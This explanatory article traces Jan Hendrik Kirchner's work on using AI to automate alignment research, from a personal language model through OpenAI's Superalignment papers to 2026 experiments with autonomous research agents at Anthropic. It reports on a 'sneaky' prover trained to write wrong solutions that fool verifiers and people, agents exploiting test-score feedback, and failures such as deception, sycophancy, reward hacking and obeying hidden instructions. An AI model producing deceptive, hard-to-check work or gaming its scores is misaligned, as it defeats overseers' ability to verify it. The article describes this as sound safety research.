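# Jan Hendrik Kirchner on automating alignment research with AI systems

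## The 2022 dataset and the plan for research assistants

Jan Hendrik Kirchner is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who has worked since 2021 on using AI systems to speed up AI safety research. Most of this work belongs to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and how to detect when they do not. It ranges from practical work, such as training a chatbot not to flatter its users, to questions closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as what it means for a machine to have a goal.

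AI can serve alignment research as a tool or as a replacement for researchers. A tool finds a paper, summarizes it or completes a line of code, while a person still decides what to study and whether the result is sound. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. Much of the interest in such agents comes from the hope that today's systems would help align stronger ones, which would then help align the next, a process called bootstrapping. The distinction between tool and replacement is blurry in practice, because a program that picks the ten papers worth reading is already making a small research judgement.

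Kirchner came to the subject from neuroscience. Their profile on the forum LessWrong, where they post as Jan, describes them as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. They then joined the alignment team at OpenAI and discussed their time there in Offspring Podcast's *Episode 23. Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*. They later moved to Anthropic, where they now work, according to *Jan Kirchner*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute. Most of their published work on automating research has several authors, but the idea began with something Kirchner built alone.

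### A language model of one person

In *Making of #IAN* (2021), Kirchner described spending a two-week holiday fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model from the research collective EleutherAI. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of text so that its output comes to resemble that text. Kirchner used about 50 megabytes of their own emails, chat messages and notes from the previous decade. They connected the resulting model, #IAN, to their note-taking program and to a keyboard on their phone.

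Kirchner justified it with an argument about work in general, that people in offices hand tasks to one another when they might instead "factor out subtasks and automate them away aggressively". The essay's examples are mostly playful (dinner plans, song lyrics, ideas for tattoos), but in a footnote Kirchner said the purpose was to build something useful for their research on aligning advanced AI.

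#IAN needed a lot of help. When Kirchner typed a question about the capital of Spain, the model produced a string of further questions. When they typed the beginning of a sentence about the capital instead, it offered Seville, and on the second try Madrid. Kirchner learned to phrase requests as unfinished sentences or lists, to ask several times, and to keep the best answer. They also sketched a way to build on this selection: save the best outputs among the notes, train the model again on the enlarged collection, and perhaps train a second model to do the choosing.

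Kirchner kept the trained #IAN model private and ruled out any use they did not monitor or filter, including a chatbot that would answer other people unsupervised. They did this to protect privacy, because the training text included conversations with friends. The later tools used the same arrangement, in which a model makes suggestions and a person decides what to do with them, but it would be a stretch to read #IAN's restrictions as an early theory of how people should supervise AI research.

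#IAN did not last. It took about 20 seconds to write a paragraph, and it needed expensive hardware running all the time, which Kirchner could not sustain once a research grant from Google ran out. In July 2025 Kirchner, in *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, their blog, introduced a successor. IAN v2 involves no fine-tuning. Anthropic's model Claude searches Kirchner's notes, writes reports on the subjects that come up most often, and proposes edits when new journal entries add to or contradict the old reports. Kirchner accepts or rejects each edit, and accepts more than 95% of them. They also require Claude to separate observation from inference and to link each observation to its source, which they found mostly cured it of inventing things.

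That acceptance rate is impressive, but the checking is very easy because Kirchner knows their own diary better than anyone else does. Reviewing prose is harder. In a later forum comment, Kirchner described writing essays by listing the claims and references, having Claude draft a paragraph at a time, and then making several editing passes. They admitted that they sometimes get lazy about a step and some "slop" ends up in the essay.

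### Tools for a whole field

In early 2022, Kirchner made their next attempt with Logan Smith and Jacques Thibodeau at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on a safety problem for a few months. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds of the alignment company Conjecture mentored the team.

The team wanted to build programs on top of language models. One might summarise existing research, another might expand a rough outline into a full draft, and a third might supply counterexamples and new directions during brainstorming. Elicit, a research assistant from the organisation Ought, already had similar aims, but the team meant to keep a person more closely involved and to fit its tools to alignment research in particular. The modest first tools were partly practice for the much more powerful assistants the team hoped for in the long run.

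The team wanted to build the assistants in 2022, when models were still weak, because it expected much stronger models to come and thought the period just after the release of one would matter most. It wanted alignment researchers to get more than their share of the benefit in the first six months. That required having the interfaces, data and engineers in place beforehand, and already knowing which tools people found useful. The team wanted models to help researchers and, eventually, to generate research themselves. OpenAI was already pursuing the second idea, which became its plan for an automated alignment researcher.

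The danger was that the same tools would speed up capabilities research, work that makes AI systems more powerful whether or not they are safe, because a program that summarises alignment papers can summarise papers on any subject. The team therefore planned to tailor its tools to the safety community and keep the tools and their methods mostly private, while publishing the collection of texts. Ethan Perez, another alignment researcher, was less worried at the time. Perez favoured some care, but thought that capabilities researchers paid less attention to the alignment community than its members imagined, and that similar ideas were already circulating.

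General models became useful to programmers, and secrecy about a few special tools could not have prevented this. A later essay, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, describes the imbalance from experience: a model may write bad code, but a user who keeps pointing out the faults ends up with code that works, while conversations about technical alignment problems felt very different. On this view, the worry in 2022 was sound, but the precaution covered the wrong tools.

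### Mapping the literature

Alignment research had to be collected before a program could help anyone with it. Much of it had never appeared in a journal or at a conference. People exchanged ideas on forums, in newsletters and in shared notes, which was fast but confused newcomers. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to gather this material in machine-readable form. Some later works, including *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), cite the paper as *Researching Alignment Research: Unsupervised Analysis*.

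The two main sources were the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site (2,138 posts), and the preprint server arXiv (707 papers). The team added 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 papers from elsewhere and 23 books. For comparison, it collected about 28,000 posts from LessWrong, 1,679 papers from neighbouring areas of AI and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. The total came to about 89 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

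Next the team sorted the forum posts and arXiv papers by subject without deciding the subjects in advance. They first used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. SPECTER takes a title and an abstract and returns 768 numbers, and documents on related subjects get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used their first two to five paragraphs instead.

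An algorithm called k-means then split the documents into groups. It starts with a number of centres chosen in advance, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats until little changes. The team chose five centres after plotting how much each extra group improved the fit, and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. Another algorithm, UMAP, compressed the 768 numbers to two so that people could view the result as a map.

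The groups got names only after that. The largest, "alignment foundations", has 988 articles and covers attempts to give the field clear concepts and a formal basis. "Agent alignment" covers systems that act in an environment, while "tool alignment" covers systems, such as language models, that turn an input into an output. "Value alignment" is about working out what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it. The smallest group, with 383 articles, is about AI governance.

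Kirchner and colleagues were encouraged that different people dominated different groups, even though SPECTER had never seen the authors' names. This is weaker support than it may seem, because people who write about one subject reuse its vocabulary, so almost any sorting by text would tend to separate authors too. The team warned that two articles in the same group might share neither a method nor an agenda. But the map did show a real division in the field between foundations research, which appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and was largely written by a handful of prolific writers, and applied work on agents and language models, which tended to go to arXiv.

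The number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to drop sharply after 2019, just as the forum was growing quickly. The team suspected that its collection, which had started from a bibliography made in 2020, was missing papers, and trained a classifier to find them. It trained the classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cited, using 80% of these papers for training and the remaining 20% for testing.

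On the test papers the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that if someone draws one alignment paper and one of the cited papers at random, the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score about three times in four. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1. Kirchner and colleagues called the performance good. It is modest for a filter meant to replace a human reader, but the task was hard because the papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment research. The classifier also reliably rejected the quantum physics papers, which was a much easier test.

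The team then ran the filter on arXiv's whole section on artificial intelligence and kept the papers that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 to the collection. With these included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell after 2019 and grew as fast as the number of forum posts. The original drop almost certainly appeared because the collection was missing papers. The true rate of growth is less certain, because an imperfect filter lets in more irrelevant papers as the number it sorts goes up.

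Three prototypes used the dataset. One was an interactive version of the map, which showed the title of any article a user selected. Another was a summariser, for which the team fine-tuned GPT-J, the model behind #IAN, on the collected texts. The most elaborate was a search engine. A user pasted in the address of a forum post, and the program found the articles with the most similar embeddings. A button marked "Explain" sent a pair of abstracts to an OpenAI model to describe their similarities and differences. These were early demonstrations, and the team did not measure whether they saved anyone time. One reader of the project's announcement had considered training a summariser on the field's main newsletter but had not tried, guessing that it would work badly even on blog posts.

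### What 22 researchers asked for

The team also sent researchers a questionnaire in March 2022, and Thibodeau posted the results that December in *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (2022). Kirchner was part of the team, but the opinions in the write-up are best read as Thibodeau's or the group's. Only 22 people responded, and they could skip questions. Thibodeau used GPT-3 to pull out the main points of the longer answers, so the summary partly reflects how the model interpreted them.

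Overall, respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. But those who programmed, many of whom studied the inner workings of neural networks, spent by far the most time writing and fixing code; one put it at 70 to 75% of the time spent on such work. Conceptual researchers read, took notes and thought. One respondent spent 60% of their time thinking alone. Another found discussing ideas the most valuable thing they did, but spent less than 2% of their time on it because they lacked the contacts to do more.

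Respondents had similar complaints. They said there was too much to read and relevant papers were hard to find. Writing was slow, and so was turning an idea into a working experiment. Several people had trouble choosing a problem. One respondent thought the biggest bottleneck was "not really knowing if an idea is good or worth sharing", which a summariser or autocomplete would not fix.

The survey then asked respondents about a list of possible tools, assuming each worked perfectly. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that could comment on drafts. Research summaries were also popular. Respondents were less enthusiastic about a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and people would vote for the best ones. Some feared that making writing easier would bury good ideas under half-digested ones. Another respondent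 pointed out that the most valuable tools on the list needed AI so capable that it might arrive too late to help. An AI that could imitate a senior researcher well enough to give useful criticism would already be close to an automated researcher.

### Two objections

John Wentworth, one of the most prolific writers in the foundations group, thought that projects of this kind usually had the wrong people. Wentworth compared them to a start-up that makes products for biologists but whose founders have never done laboratory research. Even if such a company interviewed many biologists, Wentworth put its chance of making something very useful at about a tenth of what it would be with an experienced founder. A survey like the team's did not answer this objection, because Wentworth had already assumed that competent builders would do one.

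According to Wentworth, outsiders don't see where the time goes in alignment research. Wentworth already had enough ideas, so a program that produces random ones would not help. A better coding tool would be welcome, but coding an experiment took hours or days, while working out which experiment was worth running took weeks or months. A theorem prover would not help much either, because the hard part was finding the right definitions, and a failed proof does not show how far off a definition is. Wentworth thought tools might double the pace of research on the hardest problems, or, at the very optimistic end, raise it five- to tenfold. As long as a person did the essential thinking, that person would limit the pace. Wentworth advised tool builders to do alignment research themselves first, then build for a few particular people and watch whether they became more productive.

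Thibodeau mostly agreed, and had already taken six months away from building tools to gain research experience, though that was probably not enough. The new plan was to alternate between research and tool-building, making tools for problems met in the research and using them immediately, so that every tool had at least one real user. Thibodeau still aimed for a speed-up of ten times or more, which was higher than Wentworth thought likely, and was unsure when to give up if it did not come.

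The survey partly supports Wentworth's argument and partly limits it. Coding takes up little of a conceptual researcher's time. But for the respondents who spent half or more of their time programming, a good coding tool would have removed the largest demand on their time. Wentworth's answer was that faster coding does not speed up progress on the core problems, which depends on a prior view of which problems are core.

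The second objection, raised in a forum discussion of whether AI could do original alignment research, was that there was too little suitable training data. Minerva, a Google language model, had become good at difficult mathematics after training on what one commenter put at five billion tokens of clear, correct solutions. The whole alignment dataset was around a fiftieth of that size, and few of its texts were clear, correct solutions. Much of the field consisted of arguments about what the problem was. A model trained on the dataset might learn to sound like an alignment researcher without learning to have good ideas. The remaining options were to build writing and coding assistants trained on broader text, or to find a way for models to learn much more from a small dataset.

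In 2021, Kirchner had speculated the opposite, that a good model of a person might need little data if the quality was extremely high. #IAN did little to support this. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied more practically that ordinary research would keep producing new findings, and people could train models on these to help discover the next ones. The research agents of 2026 get round the shortage differently, because they are general models that read the literature while they work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 start from a survey of earlier methods compiled by four "librarian" agents, then search the web again before choosing what to try.

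## The Superalignment plan and how people would check the work

The AI Safety Camp team had hoped that models would eventually generate research themselves, and OpenAI made this an official goal in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced that a new team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use large amounts of computing power to do far more research than people could, and to align superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) one step at a time.

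The plan started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of aligning models. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens the behaviour they rate highly. This stops working when people can no longer tell which answers are good. An automated researcher would help with that problem, but people would have to align the researcher first, and they would face the same problem in doing so.

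OpenAI intended to train its automated alignment researcher using other AI systems that help people judge difficult work, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study generalization, meaning how far training on tasks people can judge carries over to tasks they cannot. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

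Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years, and gave it the same four years to solve the core technical problems. To succeed, the team would also have to convince other researchers that it had solved them.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how it would count the 20%, so most of it could in theory have come in the fourth year. But the same sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests for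 extra chips, and Leike said publicly that the team had struggled for computing power.

Kirchner worked on the team's research, but there is no evidence that Kirchner designed the plan. The announcement credits Leike and Sutskever as authors and does not name Kirchner. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) lists Kirchner as a primary author and the work as a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team. An appendix explicitly adopts the plan, so Kirchner endorsed it as one of 12 authors. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) credits the Superalignment Games team. Kirchner and Yining Chen contributed equally, and a coin flip put Kirchner's name first.

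Kirchner left OpenAI soon afterwards. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (August 2024) named Kirchner as one of the safety researchers who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI remained.

### Handing over research one task at a time

Leike explained the plan in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected AI systems to take over one kind of task after another from everyone, rather than replace employees one by one. People would concentrate on the remaining tasks.

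Leike separated ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding and running experiments, from decisions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve oversight or what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the industry to automate the engineering anyway, so the team's job was to automate the decisions. Like Wentworth, Leike thought these decisions mattered a great deal, but he wanted AI to make them too.

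Filan doubted that such decisions could be treated as small, separate tasks, since choosing the next experiment seems to require thinking about the whole goal. Leike replied that the goal could go into the model's instructions. Training would not require waiting years to learn whether a project had succeeded, because a person could judge straight away whether a proposed direction looked better than their own ideas. Leike accepted that this might produce a less capable researcher than training on final results, but said the model only had to be useful and trustworthy, not compete with commercial products.

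They also discussed whether the same automation would speed up capabilities research. Leike argued that alignment would gain more from an equal boost because it had fewer people. This is true if automation adds a similar amount of labour to each field, but if it multiplies the output of both by ten, capabilities research keeps the same relative lead.

Leike expected the first automated researchers to bootstrap towards aligning superintelligence rather than align it directly. He wanted people to remain in control throughout, even after they could no longer understand everything the systems did.

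### How much work people can leave to AI

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, so that research output could rise by factors of ten, a hundred or a thousand. If people must still do a share h of the work on every project, they can complete at most 1/h times as many projects as before, even if AI does the rest instantly. Output can therefore grow at most tenfold if 10% of the work is left for them, and a hundredfold if 1% is left. The share has to be measured in people's time, because automating 99 tasks out of 100 can at most double output if the last one takes half the week.

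Checking counts towards this share. Suppose a researcher needs 100 hours for a project. An agent takes over everything from the idea to the written report, but the researcher still needs 10 hours to read the code, repeat the most important measurement and decide whether the conclusion follows. The researcher can now check ten projects in 100 hours, and no more than that even if the agent becomes a thousand times faster. If half the projects turn out to be wrong, the researcher spends 20 hours on checking for each sound one, and output grows only fivefold. If a clearer report cuts the checking to 5 hours per project, the limit doubles.

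Leike thought people could keep up because evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that judging work takes less effort or skill than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he called this a very general principle and applied it to alignment research. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he acknowledged exceptions (it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature) but claimed that academic research was not one.

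Even if Leike is right that evaluating research is easier than producing it, the gain depends on how much easier it is. If checking a result takes a third of the time it took to produce, output can only triple. A hundredfold increase requires checking to be a hundred times faster than production. The work may also become harder to judge as models get better at pleasing the judges. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them, though another thought it very unclear how serious this would be.

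People can get past the limit by making each check faster, or by checking only part of the work if they have good reason to trust the rest. The two papers that Kirchner co-authored at OpenAI studied these possibilities on tasks simple enough to measure.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people train an AI system smarter than they are. No such system was available, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the smarter system. This arrangement is called weak-to-strong supervision.

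The team first trained the small model, the teacher, on a task using correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the team trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The student can do better than its teacher, though it might instead learn to copy the teacher, mistakes included. A large model has already learned a great deal from reading text. It may be able to tell whether a review is positive, for instance, before anyone trains it to answer that question. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which question to answer.

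The team measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The gap between the teacher and the large model is 30 percentage points, and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it is as good as the large model trained on correct answers.

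The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions about subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size.

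The third task was to predict which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use models trained on this task to train chatbots, so it was the closest of the three to real alignment work. It also gave the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues improved on this, though no method worked on every task. On the language questions, they changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the chatbot task, they first trained the student on the conversations without labels showing which replies people preferred, which added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR.

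They also tested bootstrapping, with a small model teaching a slightly larger one, and so on up to the largest. This helped on chess, where students learned well from teachers close to their own size. It helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the chatbot task, which is the task most like alignment. That last result is discouraging because the plan to align ever stronger systems relies on this kind of bootstrapping.

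The team pointed out that the experiment might make the problem look too easy, partly because the large models had already read plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks and so were familiar with the right answers. A future system's superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. To test this, the team used an old image classifier to teach newer vision models that had never seen image labels, and the newer models still recovered roughly half the gap.

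The other, more worrying difference is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human writing. A student that can predict its teacher's labels may simply copy them. The large models in the experiment had no special practice at imitating small ones, and the largest copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller students did. When the team made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to each question, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence method, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. This test was artificially extreme, but it means the good results depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to predict.

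Students also tended to pick up more of the teacher's mistakes as training went on. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment required the correct answers. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and traces those errors mainly to the teacher's quality and to the training objective, which can make the student fit the teacher's labels too closely. The teacher needs to be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

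Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. The plan built on them also relied on assumptions that the experiment did not test, such as that the underlying models would not already be deceptive and that there would be enough time between somewhat superhuman AI and superintelligence to finish the work. But the experiment turned a vague problem into one with a score that a computer can calculate, which made it suitable for automated researchers in 2026.

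### Solutions that people can follow

Kirchner and colleagues studied legibility, which is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check AI output. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and first rewarded a large model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its explanations got worse. It solved each problem several times in one long text, and late in training the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

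The team then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on those from less heavily trained models. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, this training improved the AI's share of the work but made the human share harder.

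To prevent this, the team trained the model in a game based on earlier work by Cem Anil and others. The large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or "sneaky." It earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover.

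In each round of the game, the team first trains the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers. It then trains the prover in both roles against that verifier. The sneaky prover soon finds wrong solutions that get high scores, and the team adds these to the verifier's training for the next round, so the same trick no longer works. After several rounds, the sneaky prover needs much more training to find a wrong solution that passes.

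One problem shows how the tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

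In theory, the game should end with a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and accepted, and a verifier that rejects every wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game is at a stable outcome exactly when these two conditions hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, which isn't guaranteed to hold for real language models.

The results depended on the reward and on the relative size of the models. When the reward put playing the assigned role ahead of convincing the verifier, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different writing styles. The team suspected that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of looking for mistakes. The game worked with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computing power used in training. It became unstable with one a tenth that size, and a verifier as large as the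 prover did not become harder to fool. The team could not rule out poorly chosen settings, but suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work. Nobody knows how strong people would be relative to a future AI they had to check.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements. From round to round, they judged the solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model had written before the game, and many more of them were correct. This was the most encouraging result, because the game had trained the prover to satisfy a small model, and no person had rated its writing for clarity.

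The evidence about deception is much weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This finding comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the finding is real, it is a problem for human checking, because the game produces wrong solutions that are increasingly hard for people to spot, and only the verifier gets new training after every round.

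Training for legibility also limited accuracy. The helpful prover improved only about half as much as a model trained for correct answers alone. The team called this loss a legibility tax, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reported it as 60% accuracy, compared with 80% when training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was avoidable, because they had used one text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for a reader.

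Kim and Lee built such a system with small open models. Their solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the figure was 56.9% after a second model rewrote its solutions. A single model trained in a version of the original game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution can help a reader judge whether the answer is right, but it is not a record of how the solver reached that answer and may reveal little about why the solver chose it.

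These results may not carry over to research, mainly because the game needs problems with known answers. The verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong, and the prover's reward depends on the same marks. For many research questions no such marks exist, and the purpose of the work is to find out whether a result is right. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be legible where answers are known would stay legible where they are not, but they used a single set of problems and did not test this.

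School problems are also short, and everything needed to check them is on the page. A research report can be clear and correct line by line and still be wrong because the experiment measured the wrong thing or the agent left out the runs that failed. Spotting this takes knowledge of the field and sometimes a new experiment, so it can't be done in 45 seconds, however clear the writing is. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The easiest parts to hand over to AI systems are those where a computer can score the result.

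## Two experiments with autonomous research agents, 2026

Weak-to-strong supervision is a problem of this kind. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given it to a group of AI agents at Anthropic. Kirchner and Leike, who had both moved there from OpenAI, were among the five authors. In August, Kirchner and two co-authors tried the same approach on ten faults in current models. Both papers present the team's views without identifying Kirchner's own.

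### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The nine April agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it could write code and train models, and all shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the teacher was an older Qwen model one-eighth that size. Training the student took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

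The agents' task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the same kind of task on which students had done worst in the 2023 experiments. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. An agent could send sets of predictions to a separate server an unlimited number of times, and the server returned a PGR for each set.

Two of the authors had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

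The size of the gap is a little misleading. The two authors were tuning published methods, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done at inventing new ones. The agents also saw their scores on the test questions after every attempt and could use them to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between versions of a method. Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test.

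One of the simplest methods, called MDL Curriculum, reached a PGR of 0.68. It works like this:

1. The teacher labels every training example and gives its confidence in each label.
2. A program keeps the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident.
3. The student trains on that half, going through it twice.
4. The same student then trains on all the examples, going through them three times, with adjustments half as large as before.

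The confident half gives the student a mostly correct idea of the task, and the smaller adjustments stop the doubtful labels from undoing it. One of the stranger methods, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps an example partly based on whether it sits near others with the same label in the student's internal representation. Wen and colleagues called this idea "alien", though they could still understand it.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They adjusted settings but did not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which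 were much worse for code.

A trial on a commercial model went worse. The team used a method that estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then corrects the labels using the strong model's initial answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's production training system, the method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The initial answers were too weak to correct much. The team suspected it had asked for them too crudely, by making the model choose between A and B in a single step.

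Anthropic described this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. According to the technical post, however, the method tested had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well short of 0.97, so the trial does not show how the best method would have done. The lesson in both accounts is that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

### Ten failures in small models

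In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the agents had to improve on several tests at once, which makes such peculiarities less useful. The ten failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, inventing facts, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve.

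A team of five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours for each failure. Each agent repeatedly picked a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and posted the result for the others. The agents could not train the model on their own answers, answers from any stronger model, or material from the tests. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and had to approve it before each run.

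Three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Suppose a model starts at 0.50 on three benchmarks and training raises it to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. It has closed 80%, 40% and 20% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, so this method scores 40%. The ordinary average would be 47%. A method scores zero if any benchmark stays at its starting value. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.50 here, the ordinary average would still have been 40%.

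When Chen and colleagues let one team work on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not worked on, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

With the full sets of benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking by the small model) of the gap. The researchers also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For hidden instructions, for example, the agents practised on text tasks, while the hidden benchmark tested a model using tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also kept their gains when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

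The last test was Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tests another in scenarios it invents and a judge model scores the behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Petri was a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which the researchers had used to choose which leading method to carry forward. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, but the size of the improvement varied widely. For hidden instructions, the score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The median deception method did about as well in the audit as the winner, which suggests that the later part of the search mostly improved benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues left this question open because they had audited only four methods for each of two failures.

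Because training can also damage a model's other abilities, the researchers rejected any method that caused a clear drop in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following, but the check was loose. On instruction-following, measured with 200 prompts, a method was rejected only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered this score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to rule out chance, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Anthropic announced that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but according to the paper's appendix, the check rules out only a collapse.

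### The agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose training methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented each idea, trained the model with it three times and scored it by the same rules.

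The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the people received $150 an hour.

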